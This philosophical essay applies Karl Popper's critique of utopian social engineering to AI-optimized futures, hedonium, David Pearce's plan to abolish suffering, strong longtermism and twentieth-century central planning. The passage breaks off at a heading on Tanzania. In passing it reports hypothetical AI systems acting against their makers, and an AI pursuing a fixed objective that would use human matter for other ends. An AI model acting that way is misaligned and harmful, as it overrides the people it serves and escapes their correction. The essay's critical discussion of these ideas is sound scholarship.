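# Popper's critique of utopian social engineering and the idea of an AI-optimized world

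## Popper's two kinds of social engineering

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his account of scientific method. He also wrote one of the twentieth century's most widely read defences of liberal democracy, in which he argued against what he called Utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society according to a blueprint. The blueprint describes the ideal society, and planners fix it before they act and then judge every step by it. Popper thought such attempts end in coercion and failure, even when the planners mean well. He recommended piecemeal engineering instead, which changes one institution at a time to remove a specific evil and corrects each change in light of its results.

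Popper had human planners in mind. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since imagined a machine planner so far beyond the best human minds that it could steer the world towards the best possible future. Much of Popper's case rests on how little planners know, and that part might be weaker against a planner that knew a great deal. Other parts concern aims and power, where more knowledge may help less.

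### The texts

Popper spent the Second World War teaching in New Zealand. According to *The Open Society*, a UCL Press chapter on this period of his work, he had long kept his criticisms of Marxism to himself for fear of weakening the forces opposed to Hitler, but stopped doing so when Germany occupied Austria in March 1938. He began a study of method in the social sciences. Its sections on Plato kept growing, and he ended up with two books, which he called his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

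Popper developed his argument against Utopian engineering over several texts. An early version is the 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society*. Chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) repeats much of the lecture almost word for word and adds an attack on Plato, whom Popper took to be the first great Utopian engineer. *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947 and published in 1948, explains why disagreement about ideals tends to end in force. *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, gives the more technical treatment.

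Popper approved of social engineering, provided it was the right kind. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, points out that Popper's basic distinction is between social engineering and historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws that let us predict its course. A thoroughgoing historicist thinks planning is pointless because the outcome is already settled, whereas a social engineer thinks people can shape their institutions to suit their own aims. Popper then divides social engineering into Utopian and piecemeal kinds.

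### The utopian's reasoning

Popper set out the case for utopian engineering before attacking it, and he called it convincing and attractive. On this view, people act rationally to the degree that they pursue an aim consciously and consistently and choose means that fit it. Anyone who wants to act rationally must therefore first choose an aim, and it must be the ultimate one. Much of what people call an aim, such as higher output or a new constitution, is really a step towards something else, and a politician who forgets this will never ask whether the step leads there.

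For the utopian, the ultimate aim of politics is the ideal state. Planners need at least a rough outline of it to choose their means, and without one their reforms lack direction. They must therefore draw up this blueprint before they plan, and plan before they act. In *Utopia and Violence* Popper adds that the utopian needs a second blueprint, of the historical path from the present to the goal.

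Popper remarks there that many people who accept this way of reasoning would be astonished to hear that it leads to utopian results. It is hard to see at first which step to reject. Popper accepts the first step, that we can judge whether an action is rational only relative to some end, but he denies that the end must be a final condition of society. Stopping an epidemic is also an end, and a government can judge its hospitals by it without holding any view about the perfect state. Anyone whose ends include human happiness and misery has to count what a measure does to people now as well as what it may contribute later.

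The dispute therefore depends on whether "rational politics needs the final end" follows from "rational action needs an end". Popper seems right that it does not. The utopian can reply that without some idea of the final end, nobody can say how to rank one evil against another, or whether curing this one will rule out something much better. Popper gives a practical answer to the ranking problem, which is that people can usually tell which miseries are the most urgent. He says less about the risk of ruling out something better.

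### Piecemeal engineering

The piecemeal engineer may have an ideal society in mind, but he does not use it to guide his reforms. Perfection is far off, if it is attainable at all, while every generation, including the people alive today, has a claim on him. Popper describes this as mainly a claim not to be made unhappy where this can be avoided, rather than a claim to be made happy, since no institution can make a person happy. The piecemeal engineer therefore looks for the greatest and most urgent evils of his society and fights those.

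The piecemeal engineer's blueprints cover single institutions. The examples in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* are health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, government budgets designed to counter a depression, and educational reform. If one of these goes wrong, the damage is limited and can be repaired without great difficulty, so people quarrel about them less. That leaves more room for compromise and democratic methods.

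Popper also regarded such reforms as experiments. A new tax or penal law changes one institution while the rest of society carries on as before, and he thought even a man who opens a shop is conducting an experiment of this kind. The utopian can concede that nobody yet knows how to build a new society, but argue that this is why someone must try, and that the experiment must include the whole of society because a trial of socialism in one factory or village would show very little. Popper agreed about the village, because an isolated community is like a laboratory and we want to know how things work under normal conditions. But he thought the utopian had overlooked the possibility of experimenting on one institution at a time within an existing society.

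Popper thought such experiments teach more because the experimenter can tell which measure produced which result, which a planner who changes everything at once cannot do. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that, in practice, large plans produce so many surprises that planners have to improvise one repair after another, which he called "unplanned planning".

Piecemeal engineering, so described, combines two pieces of advice. The first is to make changes small enough that planners can see their effects and undo them. The second is to work against evils rather than toward ideals. Popper treats the two as a package, and they usually go together, but a planner that follows only one does not automatically get the protection of the other. A government might pursue a grand ideal through small, reversible steps, or attack one definite evil with a single enormous measure that nobody can undo.

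### The six premises

Popper did not number his reasons. Spread over the four texts, they come to six premises.

1. **We lack the factual knowledge.** Nobody can calculate the consequences of rebuilding a whole society, because knowledge of facts has to rest on experience and we have too little experience of planning on that scale.
2. **We learn only by trial and error.** A complete reconstruction would contain many mistakes, and only a long and laborious series of small adjustments could remove them.
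3. **Science cannot settle ends.** Physics will not tell a scientist whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb, and social science cannot tell a planner which ideal society to aim at.
4. **Ends change during construction.** The work takes so long, and unsettles so much, that the ideal of those who drew up the blueprint may no longer be the ideal of those who have to finish it.
5. **Rebuilding needs concentrated power, and such power stops hearing complaints.** A project that inconveniences so many people for so long has to ignore or suppress objections, and the reasonable ones, which would have told the planners what was going wrong, disappear with the rest.
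6. **Evils are easier to agree on than ideals.** Those who suffer from poverty or war can describe it and others can check what they say, while an ideal society exists only in somebody's imagination.

This list leaves out violence because Popper derives it from the other points. If no argument can decide between two ideals, the utopian must win over his rivals or crush them. If ideals tend to shift while society is being rebuilt, he must keep the aim constant by force, which for Popper includes propaganda and the suppression of criticism. Popper said in Brussels that the planners would have to be "omniscient as well as omnipotent", which he meant as a reduction to absurdity.

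Popper tied some of these premises more closely than others to his own time and to human beings. On factual knowledge, he says only that the sociology needed for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present". He makes a much broader claim about learning, that in all matters we can learn only through mistakes and improvements. The premise about ends is a point of logic. Cornelissen traces it to Popper's strict distinction between facts and decisions, which holds that no statement about what anyone ought to do follows from a statement about how things are, however well established. If that is correct, it applies to any reasoner, however clever.

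Cornelissen also argues that this line creates a problem for Popper himself. If reason in the scientific sense can only pick means, then the piecemeal engineer's choice of ends has no more rational backing than the utopian's, and the contrast between the two becomes hard to maintain. The objection has some force, since choosing which evil to fight first is also a choice of ends. Popper partly answers it in *Utopia and Violence*, where he holds that ends lie largely beyond scientific argument but are still open to rational criticism, and grants that his own commitment to reason rests on a kind of faith. Piecemeal engineers can also leave open what would be best, because they need only agree that something is intolerable. This makes agreement more likely, but it does not make the choice scientific, though Popper's talk of bringing scientific method into politics can give the impression that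 it does.

### What Popper does not claim

Popper denied, each time he set out this argument, that it expressed a general distrust of ideals. He did not say that ideals are unrealizable, and he pointed out that people had dogmatically declared many things impossible that later came about, such as institutions that keep the peace within a state. He saw no reason why an international court and police force could not keep the peace between states.

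Popper thought piecemeal reform could be ambitious. He recommended a minimum income for everybody, an end to unemployment, and the fight against illiteracy and epidemic disease. The 1944 text of *The Poverty of Historicism* sets no upper limit on what piecemeal engineering may take on. Constitutional reform can count as piecemeal, and a series of piecemeal reforms may end up changing a society's class structure. In that text, the piecemeal engineer differs from the Utopian engineer in being cautious and ready for surprises. He keeps an open mind about how far a reform can go, whereas the Utopian engineer has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary.

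This concession makes the position more plausible but less clear. If a new constitution can be piecemeal, we can't tell from the size of a reform which kind of engineering it is. We have to ask how the reformers proceed, especially whether they can find out what their change did and can still reverse it.

Popper objected to the ambition to clear away an entire society and start again. He found the clearest example in Plato's *Republic*, where the philosophers who are to found the ideal city ask for a clean canvas and get it by sending everyone over the age of ten out into the country. The comparison with painting fails, he thought, because the planners, along with their standards of decency and their hopes for a better world, are part of the society they propose to wipe away. They would have to stand outside the social world, which no one can do. People also have to go on living in a society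 while planners rebuild it.

The most concrete objection is that mechanical engineers plan complicated machines as a whole, and sometimes the entire factory that makes them, so social engineers should be able to plan a society in the same way. Popper replied that mechanical engineers can do this because they, or others before them, have already made the mistakes. A new engine combines many small improvements to older ones. The designer usually builds a model and adjusts its parts repeatedly before drawing the final plans, and factory planners likewise learn from what went wrong in earlier factories. Wholesale planning works only where piecemeal work has first supplied detailed experience, and only within the range of that experience. Popper added that few manufacturers would put a new engine into production from a blueprint alone, even if the greatest expert had drawn it.

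This is a good reply, but it concedes that large-scale planning can be perfectly rational once enough experience has accumulated. Popper objects to planning a society in the same way because that experience is missing, but it might one day turn up, or a planner might get it by some route Popper did not consider. The remark about the greatest expert works against this concession, because the manufacturer wants to see the engine run even though he does not doubt the expert's ability.

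### The two assumptions that could save utopianism

A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, would be a greater expert than any Popper had in view. It would be better than any human at running an economy or designing a legal system, as well as at mathematics. To use it to optimize the world, someone would have to give it an objective, which is the quantity or goal that an optimizing system tries to maximize or minimize. A delivery firm's route-planning software, for example, may have total driving time as its objective. It compares possible routes and picks the one with the lowest total, giving no weight to anything the total leaves out, such as how tired the drivers get.

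An AI-optimized future is the same idea on the largest scale, with AI arranging society, or all the resources within reach, to score as high as possible on some objective. An objective is less detailed than a blueprint of the finished society. It only provides a way to score societies, and the AI works out which one scores highest, so the people who wrote the objective may have little idea what they will get. But an objective plays the same role in the utopian's argument as a blueprint, because it is fixed at the start and then used as the standard for judging each step.

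Popper stated what it would take to make such a procedure rational. In both the lecture and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he writes that only a belief in one absolute and unchanging ideal can save the Utopian approach, together with two further assumptions:

- (a) that there are rational methods for determining, once and for all, what this ideal is;
- (b) that there are rational methods for determining the best means of realizing it.

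He thought that spelling these out was almost enough to refute them. He grew firmer about the first over time. In the 1940 lecture, he says that Plato might have doubted whether a rational method for finding the ultimate aim exists, since Plato relied on a chosen few who see the ideal by a kind of intuition. In the book, he says that even the most ardent Platonists would admit there is no such method. When two people who rely on intuition see different ideals, they can settle the matter only by power.

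Popper's use of "only" means that utopianism is futile unless the conditions he names are met. He does not claim that a planner who met them would be safe to obey. A planner that knew both the right aim and the best means might not need to hear complaints, but the people living under it would still want some way to tell whether it had that knowledge.

Proposals to have a superintelligence remake the world imply that the assumptions Popper found missing may yet come true. The claim is most direct about the means, namely that a machine that knew far more than any government, and could foresee the effects of its measures, would find out what to build without first making all the mistakes. The hope is more tentative about the aim. Some proposals leave the choice of aim to human beings, and in others the machine is meant to find it, either by making more progress in ethics than philosophers have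 or by working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

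## Which proposals for AI are utopian in Popper's sense

In ordinary speech a utopian plan is one that is too good to come true, and by that standard most hopeful writing about superintelligence is utopian. Popper meant something narrower. His account of the Utopian engineer gives three tests:

- End-state: the proposal fixes the final condition before anyone acts and uses it to judge each step.
- Scope: its object is the whole of society rather than one institution.
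- Agency: one authority has to carry it out.

A proposal that passes a test is utopian in that respect. Popper treats the single authority as a consequence of the other two features, since nobody can hold a whole society to one plan for decades while other people work toward different goals. Agency still needs its own test, because a proposal about AI may name a planner but no final state, or describe a final state that nobody is supposed to build.

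The tests also show which of Popper's premises a proposal's defenders have to answer. If the proposal has a fixed end-state, they have to answer his doubts about ends; if it plans the whole of society, his doubts about knowledge and learning; and if it relies on a single authority, his worry that complaints will go unheard.

An objective can count as a utopian end state as easily as a detailed blueprint can. The test is whether people can still revise the goal once the work has begun. Plato's ideal city owed something to Sparta, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Sparta organized itself almost entirely around internal stability and military prowess. Neither goal describes a city, but putting them above everything else rules out most kinds of city.

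### Hedonium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word in 2012, according to *Hedonium*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might make it. The AI would turn matter into efficient computers and run digital minds on them in states of euphoria, leaving out any mental faculty not required for pleasure. Such minds might have no use for memory, language or one another, so the result would hardly be a society.

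Human beings would not survive a full conversion. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently per kilogram and second, so an AI whose goal was to maximize pleasure would use our matter for something else. Its designers might give it this goal, or it might adopt the goal by itself if hedonism were the true morality and every sufficiently intelligent agent recognized that truth and acted on it. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people and animals keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

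*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post for effective altruists, proposes that self-replicating probes spread at close to the speed of light and convert as much unthinking matter as they can into hedonium. The writer insists that this is not a parody of utilitarianism, and holds that even a slight increase in the odds of such an outcome would be worth more than almost any other good work.

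This is a very clear case of Utopian engineering. Its supporters specify the end state down to the quantity per unit of mass. The plan covers all reachable matter, and either a single AI or a fleet of identical probes would carry it out. If a later generation decided that the objective was a mistake, it would have great difficulty catching probes already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

A reserve for living beings would weaken the case for calling the proposal utopian because of its scope. If people kept their own galaxy, they would not have to live through the reconstruction, and much of what Popper says about the misery of the transitional generation would no longer apply. The philosopher David Pearce considers a similar compromise in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*. He guesses that most people would not care if somebody converted a rock on the far side of the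 moon into utilitronium, which means much the same as hedonium.

However, one reader who replied to the forum post wants the matter used for art, culture and many kinds of conscious being, and refuses to hand over 99.9999 per cent of the universe to people who just want hedonium. The reader offers to trade instead. Popper expected conflict when people have different ultimate aims for the same world. Moving the dispute to distant galaxies gives them more to bargain with but doesn't settle it. The post also describes the reserve as a hedge, in case existence has some meaning beyond the sum of pleasure. This allows for the possibility that the objective may be wrong, but still commits nearly everything to it.

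### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

Pearce is harder to place, partly because his programme has changed over the years. In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2007) claims that social reform alone can't make people much happier, because each of us tends to return to a partly inherited level of well-being after good or bad events. The citizens of every earlier utopia, left-wing or right-wing, would therefore have stayed about as anxious and jealous as before. Pearce wants to raise this level, mainly by genetic engineering, so that even people's low points would be pleasant. They would still feel better at some times than at others, and these differences, which he calls "gradients" of well-being, would guide their behaviour as pain and pleasure do now.

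The plan only partly meets the end-state test. Its goal of ending involuntary suffering is fixed, but that goal sets only a minimum and leaves much else open. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven, for example, could go on doing so. Pearce contrasts this with classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering and so seems to require converting all accessible matter into whatever produces the most happiness. A negative utilitarian, who gives reducing suffering priority or counts nothing else, could stop once suffering had ended. Suffering is also the kind of definite evil that Popper told reformers to fight.

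Popper, however, hoped to make life "a little less terrible" in each generation, and he had in mind particular miseries that the sufferers themselves could report. Pearce wants to remove the capacity for misery from every creature that has it. His plans are much broader in scope than those of the most ambitious planners Popper wrote about. In 2007 he proposed to redesign the global ecosystem and rewrite the genomes of vertebrates, so that animals would no longer starve or eat one another alive. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019), he expected the entire biosphere to become "programmable" soon. Animals can't tell a planner that their new ecosystem is going wrong, except by dying or behaving oddly, so its managers would have to discover most of the errors unaided.

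Pearce's texts differ on who would carry out the project. In 2007 he expected it to be driven mainly by parental choice. He thought that most parents, given the option, would pick genes for a cheerful child, and that the rest of the living world would benefit because most people are at least weakly benevolent. He observed that shoppers will buy free-range eggs that cost a penny more, but that sales fall sharply when the difference is 20 pence, so the project has to make kindness nearly free. This argument involves no central planner, although he allowed that societies might one day control reproduction centrally if people stopped ageing and the population kept growing.

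In a later interview, quoted in *Suffering Abolitionism*, Pearce calls for a hundred-year plan and names the World Health Organization as a body that could implement it. In *A 100-Year Plan to Fix the Problem of Suffering*, Pearce (2025) argues that AI should have the well-being of all sentient creatures as its primary goal, and that every cubic metre of the biosphere will soon be open to "benevolent surveillance and compassionate micromanagement". This version of his proposal comes close to passing all three tests.

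A year later, a new edition of the 2007 manifesto took a more cautious tone. In it, Pearce (2026) says he doesn't want to redesign ecosystems all at once, and asks for "sequenced, monitored, reversible progress" in editing human genes. Researchers would observe edited animals for two or three generations before trying similar changes in human embryos. They would also test gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, in contained environments before any release. He thinks governance may be harder than the science, because the programme needs international agreements that don't yet exist and a consensus across cultures.

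Popper would have considered this the right way to run an experiment. But the steps still lead towards a total goal, and a gene drive that has spread through a wild population is much harder to reverse than a tax. The 2026 programme is utopian in scope and partly utopian in its end-state. It would be utopian in agency only if somebody decided to go ahead without the consensus.

### Bostrom's solved world and Amodei's cured one

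Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores a hypothetical future and, despite its title, does not propose a plan for reaching it. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence has arrived and gone well, that technology is mature and that people govern themselves tolerably, and he asks what people would do with their time. Machines would do all the work better, including much that people now do for its own sake, such as raising children, and drugs or brain implants could supply any mood on demand. He considers several kinds of utopia, from one with good government and culture to one in which people can reshape their own minds at will, and spends most of the book on whether people could still have a purpose in them.

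Bostrom's book has the widest possible scope, but he recommends no single end-state and appoints nobody to bring one about. Popper did not object to that kind of book. He allowed that people might feel deeply indebted to an ideal's "inspiring vision", provided they did not think they had to work to realize it. A book like Bostrom's can even support Popper's argument, because anyone who tries to describe a perfect life in detail soon notices how many of the details are in dispute.

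*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is closer to practical politics. Amodei imagines millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, and estimates that they could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He expects them to help prevent or cure most infectious diseases, cancers and mental illnesses, and hopes for rapid economic growth in poor countries. He is less sure about democracy and the meaning of work.

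These changes would reach into every part of society, so the essay's scope is somewhat like the Utopian engineer's. But Amodei treats the problems one by one and doesn't describe a finished society against which to judge progress, and many laboratories, firms and governments would share the work. He also suggests that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to other countries on condition that they don't oppose the coalition. This is less reassuring about who would be in control, because outsiders could not easily overrule the coalition, even though it isn't a single planner and he wants it to protect open societies.

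In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei turns to what might go wrong: AI systems that act against their makers, terrorists with biological weapons, governments or companies that use AI to seize power, and the loss of jobs. He recommends narrow rules against each danger, starting with laws that require developers to disclose how they test their systems, and stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows. Popper recommended roughly this approach, with limited measures against specific evils and room to revise them. The essay meets none of the tests for utopianism except, in part, scope.

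A proposal to use AI only to find cures is the least utopian. Popper recommended fighting epidemics, and an AI that designs vaccines is a new way to do that. Doctors can test each vaccine on its own and withdraw it if it does harm, without agreeing about the perfect society. Vaccines and drugs that doubled the human lifespan would transform society, but the proposal still wouldn't be utopian, because the criteria for utopianism concern what people plan, and nobody would have planned the transformation.

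The merits of a machine built to find cures should not count in favour of building a general superintelligence because it would, among other things, cure diseases. Popper warned reformers against pursuing such aims through a distant ideal instead of "by direct means". A superintelligence is a tool rather than an ideal society, so the warning doesn't fit exactly. But people who put off a malaria programme because they expect a machine to solve everything soon are making the mistake he had in mind.

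### The sums behind strong longtermism

Critics often call a moral theory, longtermism, utopian, rather than any machine. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form, in which it is the most important priority. They have argued that when we compare actions, we can often start by ignoring their effects over the next hundred or even thousand years, and use those effects only as a tiebreaker when the longer-run effects are about equal.

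They can say this because of an expected-value calculation. One multiplies the change in the probability of an outcome by the number of lives that depend on it. Suppose that humanity, if it avoids extinction, will have a future containing 10^16 lives, or ten million billion, and that some measure raises the chance of this future by one in a billion:

10^-9 × 10^16 = 10^7

The measure has only a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference, but it counts as saving ten million expected lives. The calculation therefore favours it by a factor of ten over saving a million people for certain.

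Bostrom used the same figure, 10^16 lives, and called it conservative because it ignores space colonization and software minds. David Thorstad's series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which argues that such estimates are inflated, quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. That reduction is 10^-8, which multiplied by 10^16 gives a hundred million lives.

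If we count only the eight billion or so people alive now, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction is worth about eight lives. Nearly all of the ten million in the original calculation come from people who don't exist yet. But a reduction of a whole percentage point would be worth eighty million lives today, enough to justify a great deal of spending on reducing the risk without considering the far future.

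The calculation is simple, but people dispute its assumptions. To accept the result, one has to agree that adding a future life is as good as saving a present one, that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its full expected value, and that somebody can tell a one-in-a-billion improvement from no improvement or a change for the worse.

### Masrani and Torres

The critic Vaden Masrani took up the last of these points in late 2020. He compared two estimates in a draft by Greaves and MacAskill, in which a donor named Shivani can give $10,000 either to a malaria charity, saving about three lives, or to work against a repressive world government, saving a hundred in expectation. The malaria figure rests on years of measurement. The other comes from multiplying a 1 per cent chance of a world government by further guesses about how much grants would improve it and whether the improvement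 would last. Masrani complained that the method puts knowledge and guesswork into the same equation, so an option supported by guesswork comes out ahead whenever someone chooses a large enough population.

He then attacked the calculation's two assumptions, that the expected future is vast and that we should not favour the present. Against the first, he argued that there are infinitely many possible futures, and that proportions in an infinite collection depend on its order. If black and white balls alternate for ever, half of them seem to be black, but if we rearrange the same balls into a pattern of two black for each white, two thirds do. He concluded that the expected size of the future is undefined. He also relied on Popper's argument that nobody can predict a history that depends on knowledge not yet discovered.

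The argument from infinity would also rule out estimates that Masrani accepts. Next week could go in infinitely many ways, yet he still trusts the estimate for malaria nets. We sort the possibilities into a few groups, such as "the child lives" and "the child dies", and give each a probability. We can do the same with extinction and survival, but we lack evidence for those probabilities, so his complaint about invented figures is the stronger objection.

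His argument against the second assumption was that tomorrow may never come. That is a reason to discount the future for being uncertain, which longtermists already do, but not a reason to care less about a future person whose existence we could count on. His moral argument is better. There will always be another thousand years ahead, so if we should look past the next thousand, every later generation should do the same, and the people who are suffering would never have their turn.

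Here he quoted *Utopia and Violence*, where Popper says that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Popper argued that one generation's misery may not serve merely as a means to the happiness of later ones, however great the promised happiness and however many generations would enjoy it. Popper also thought we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. In his view, all generations have an equal right to consideration, but our immediate duties are to the present one and the next.

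The sentence therefore limits what we may do to people, or leave undone for them, regardless of any estimate of the future. Someone could accept every number in the ten-million calculation and still deny that it justifies neglecting a million people who are dying now. A strong longtermist has to reject Popper's limit or explain why it doesn't apply.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres thinks the danger goes beyond neglect. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres argues that leading longtermists have a particular ideal future in mind, in which "posthumans" succeed humans, colonize space and run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds. Compared with a total of 10^58 such minds, any disaster that leaves a few survivors looks small. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples", and a passage in which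 the longtermist Nick Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate more and so affect the future more. Torres asks whether any means would be off-limits for an end worth that much. Häggström, who himself takes the risk from AI very seriously, has worried about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's calculations to heart.

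Some of this evidence is weaker than Torres makes it sound. Bostrom uses "ripples" to describe how little past disasters changed the long-run course of the species, and he calls those disasters tragic in the same sentence. His remark would justify harm only if the total were the only thing that counted. Beckstead's passage does draw a practical conclusion, but only about where to send help. Torres also notes that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and worldwide surveillance as options for protecting humanity's potential. Torres gives no case in which longtermists have carried out or proposed a massacre; the argument is about what their reasoning would permit someone with an army to do.

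### What the replies establish

Longtermists can answer that they accept moral limits. Torres reports that some of them have proposed constraints on what we may do for the far future, and a constraint against killing blocks the worst inferences however large the numbers get. Such a constraint does less to prevent neglect, because a donor who moves money from malaria nets to a speculative research project breaks no rule against harming anyone. Longtermists can also appeal to moral uncertainty. Another reply to the hedonium post says that they would help to create hedonium only if it were the right thing to do, and that converting the universe would be a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethics. The plan is to survive and think first, perhaps in what MacAskill calls a long reflection. People who reason like this have not fixed an end-state, so they are not utopians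 by the first test.

A second answer is that avoiding extinction needs no blueprint. In 1947, Popper thought that the new weapons might destroy civilization within a decade of the war, and he wanted international institutions to prevent this. A nuclear war or an engineered plague is as concrete an evil as poverty, and people with opposite ideals can work together against it. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a critique written for effective altruists, reports that the writers Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias think this century's risks already give people enough reason to act, for their own sake and their children's. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees. He thinks that if we leave out future generations, such work is not much more cost-effective than the best present-day charity.

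This answer holds for extinction, but longtermists often speak more broadly of existential risk, which they define to include anything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Judging what would destroy that potential requires some idea of what it is a potential for. Suppose people settled into a modest and comfortable life on Earth and never left. Someone who hopes for a galaxy full of minds might call this an existential catastrophe, even if the people living that life saw nothing wrong with it. Aiming to prevent such an outcome reintroduces a picture of the ideal society.

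Longtermism doesn't require techno-utopianism, although many people hold both beliefs. Bostrom reached 10^16 future lives without assuming space travel or digital minds, so someone who finds both repellent can still do the ten-million calculation. The largest estimates of future population do depend on those technologies. Torres rejects longtermism but not concern for the distant future, and holds that people matter equally whenever they live.

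Many effective altruists pay for insecticide-treated nets and deworming pills, which fits Popper's recipe for reform almost exactly, and Masrani praises this work. Defenders can cite it in the movement's favour, but it doesn't support strong longtermism, which would move the money elsewhere. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calculates how much spending that view could justify, using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 given to the best health charities saves 0.025 lives, or one life for $4,000. If the future holds 10^24 people, reducing existential risk by 2.5 × 10^-26 would do as much good for the same $100. At that price, it would be worth giving the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk by half a trillionth of one per cent.

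No one can measure such a reduction, so the charge of utopianism still has force here. Popper wanted reformers to take steps whose results they could check. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* compares a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria with a grant to legal scholars drafting a model treaty on space settlement. The health workers can find out within a year or two whether fewer children fell ill. The scholars may never learn whether their treaty prevented a war or had no effect, but the number of future people is so large that the calculation can favour them anyway. The paper recommends the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's approach of weighing several separate lines of evidence, so that the decision doesn't rest on a single guess. Longtermists can adopt this approach, and many do give to both kinds of cause, but those who adopt it no longer rely on the calculation to decide.

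The charge of utopianism therefore doesn't fit longtermists in general. Most of them have no blueprint and name no planner, and they can defend much of their work on behalf of people alive today. The charge does fit strong longtermism when someone uses it as a complete guide to action, because they then put a quantity that nobody can observe ahead of the claims of living people. Even then, strong longtermism lacks an authority to carry it out. A superintelligence whose fixed objective was the expected value of the long-run future would be such an authority, and would meet all three tests for utopianism.

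## What the planned transformations of the twentieth century show

No machine has yet run a society, so the evidence about remaking one from a plan comes from governments. The most relevant attempts are Soviet central planning, China's Great Leap Forward, the forced resettlement of Tanzania's farmers, and China's one-child policy, whose advocates used a mathematical model to work out their target. All four did great harm, but for different reasons, and more intelligent planners would have removed only some of those reasons. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott gave the best-known explanation of why such schemes fail.

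### Soviet central planning

The Soviet leaders wanted to turn a mostly peasant country into an industrial power in about a decade, without private owners or markets. From 1928 they pursued this through five-year plans. The state planning committee, Gosplan, tried to match the supply of each important material to the demand for it, ministries divided the totals among their factories, and each factory manager had a target to meet. Lenin had already described the discipline this would take. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong's (1999) review of Scott's book, quotes a passage in which Lenin wants thousands of people to subordinate "their will to the will of one".

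The plans required grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. From 1929 the state forced peasants into collective farms and took much of what they grew. Harvests fell, and most historians' estimates put deaths in the famine of the early 1930s between about 5.5 and 8.7 million, with Ukraine and Kazakhstan hit hardest. DeLong reports that Scott thought the high figure of around ten million deaths for collectivization as a whole had become more credible as the archives opened. Scott also thought that collectivization had served Stalin rather well. It was a bad way to grow food, but it let the state decide what farmers planted, hold down their pay and take a large share of the crop.

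In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because planners counted their output in tons. Under such a target, a factory loses by making a light chandelier, even if every customer wants one. Other units create similar problems. If planners count pieces, the factory does best with many small chandeliers, and if they count roubles, it does best with expensive materials. Managers also hid part of their capacity, because the ministry raised the next year's target after a good year. Everyone concerned, including Khrushchev, knew what chandeliers were for, but the ministry had no easy way to find out whether people liked the ones they got, and customers could not buy from anyone else.

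Under central planning, Soviet industry grew very fast in the 1930s, armed the country for the war against Germany and later put the first satellite into orbit. Planning worked best when leaders wanted a few things they could count or test, such as steel, tanks and rockets, and worst when it had to meet the many small wants of households.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to industrialize China within a few years and to overtake Britain in steel. The Communist Party merged farms into communes of several thousand households, many with shared canteens. It sent millions of peasants away from the fields to build dams and to smelt iron in backyard furnaces, which produced mostly useless metal. It also told farmers to sow seed much more densely, on the theory that plants of the same kind would not compete.

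Officials won praise for promising enormous harvests and risked denunciation for reporting ordinary ones. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, but the harvest was about 200 million according to later official figures. It then used the inflated reports to set how much grain villages had to hand over. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state collected some 67 million of it, roughly two-fifths. It sold part of this back to the villages but exported more than four million tonnes while people starved.

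Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine run from about 15 million to 55 million. Many demographers estimate around 30 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The range is wide because everyone has to guess how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in normal years.

The Chinese government blamed the famine on the weather, which was poor in some provinces. But the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that in 1959 death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a crop failure. They argue this happened because the state set each region's deliveries in advance, took proportionally more from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

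Some of the truth did reach Mao. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the exaggerated figures and the waste. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others who might agree with him. Local officials went back to promising too much, and deaths peaked in 1960.

### Villagization in Tanzania

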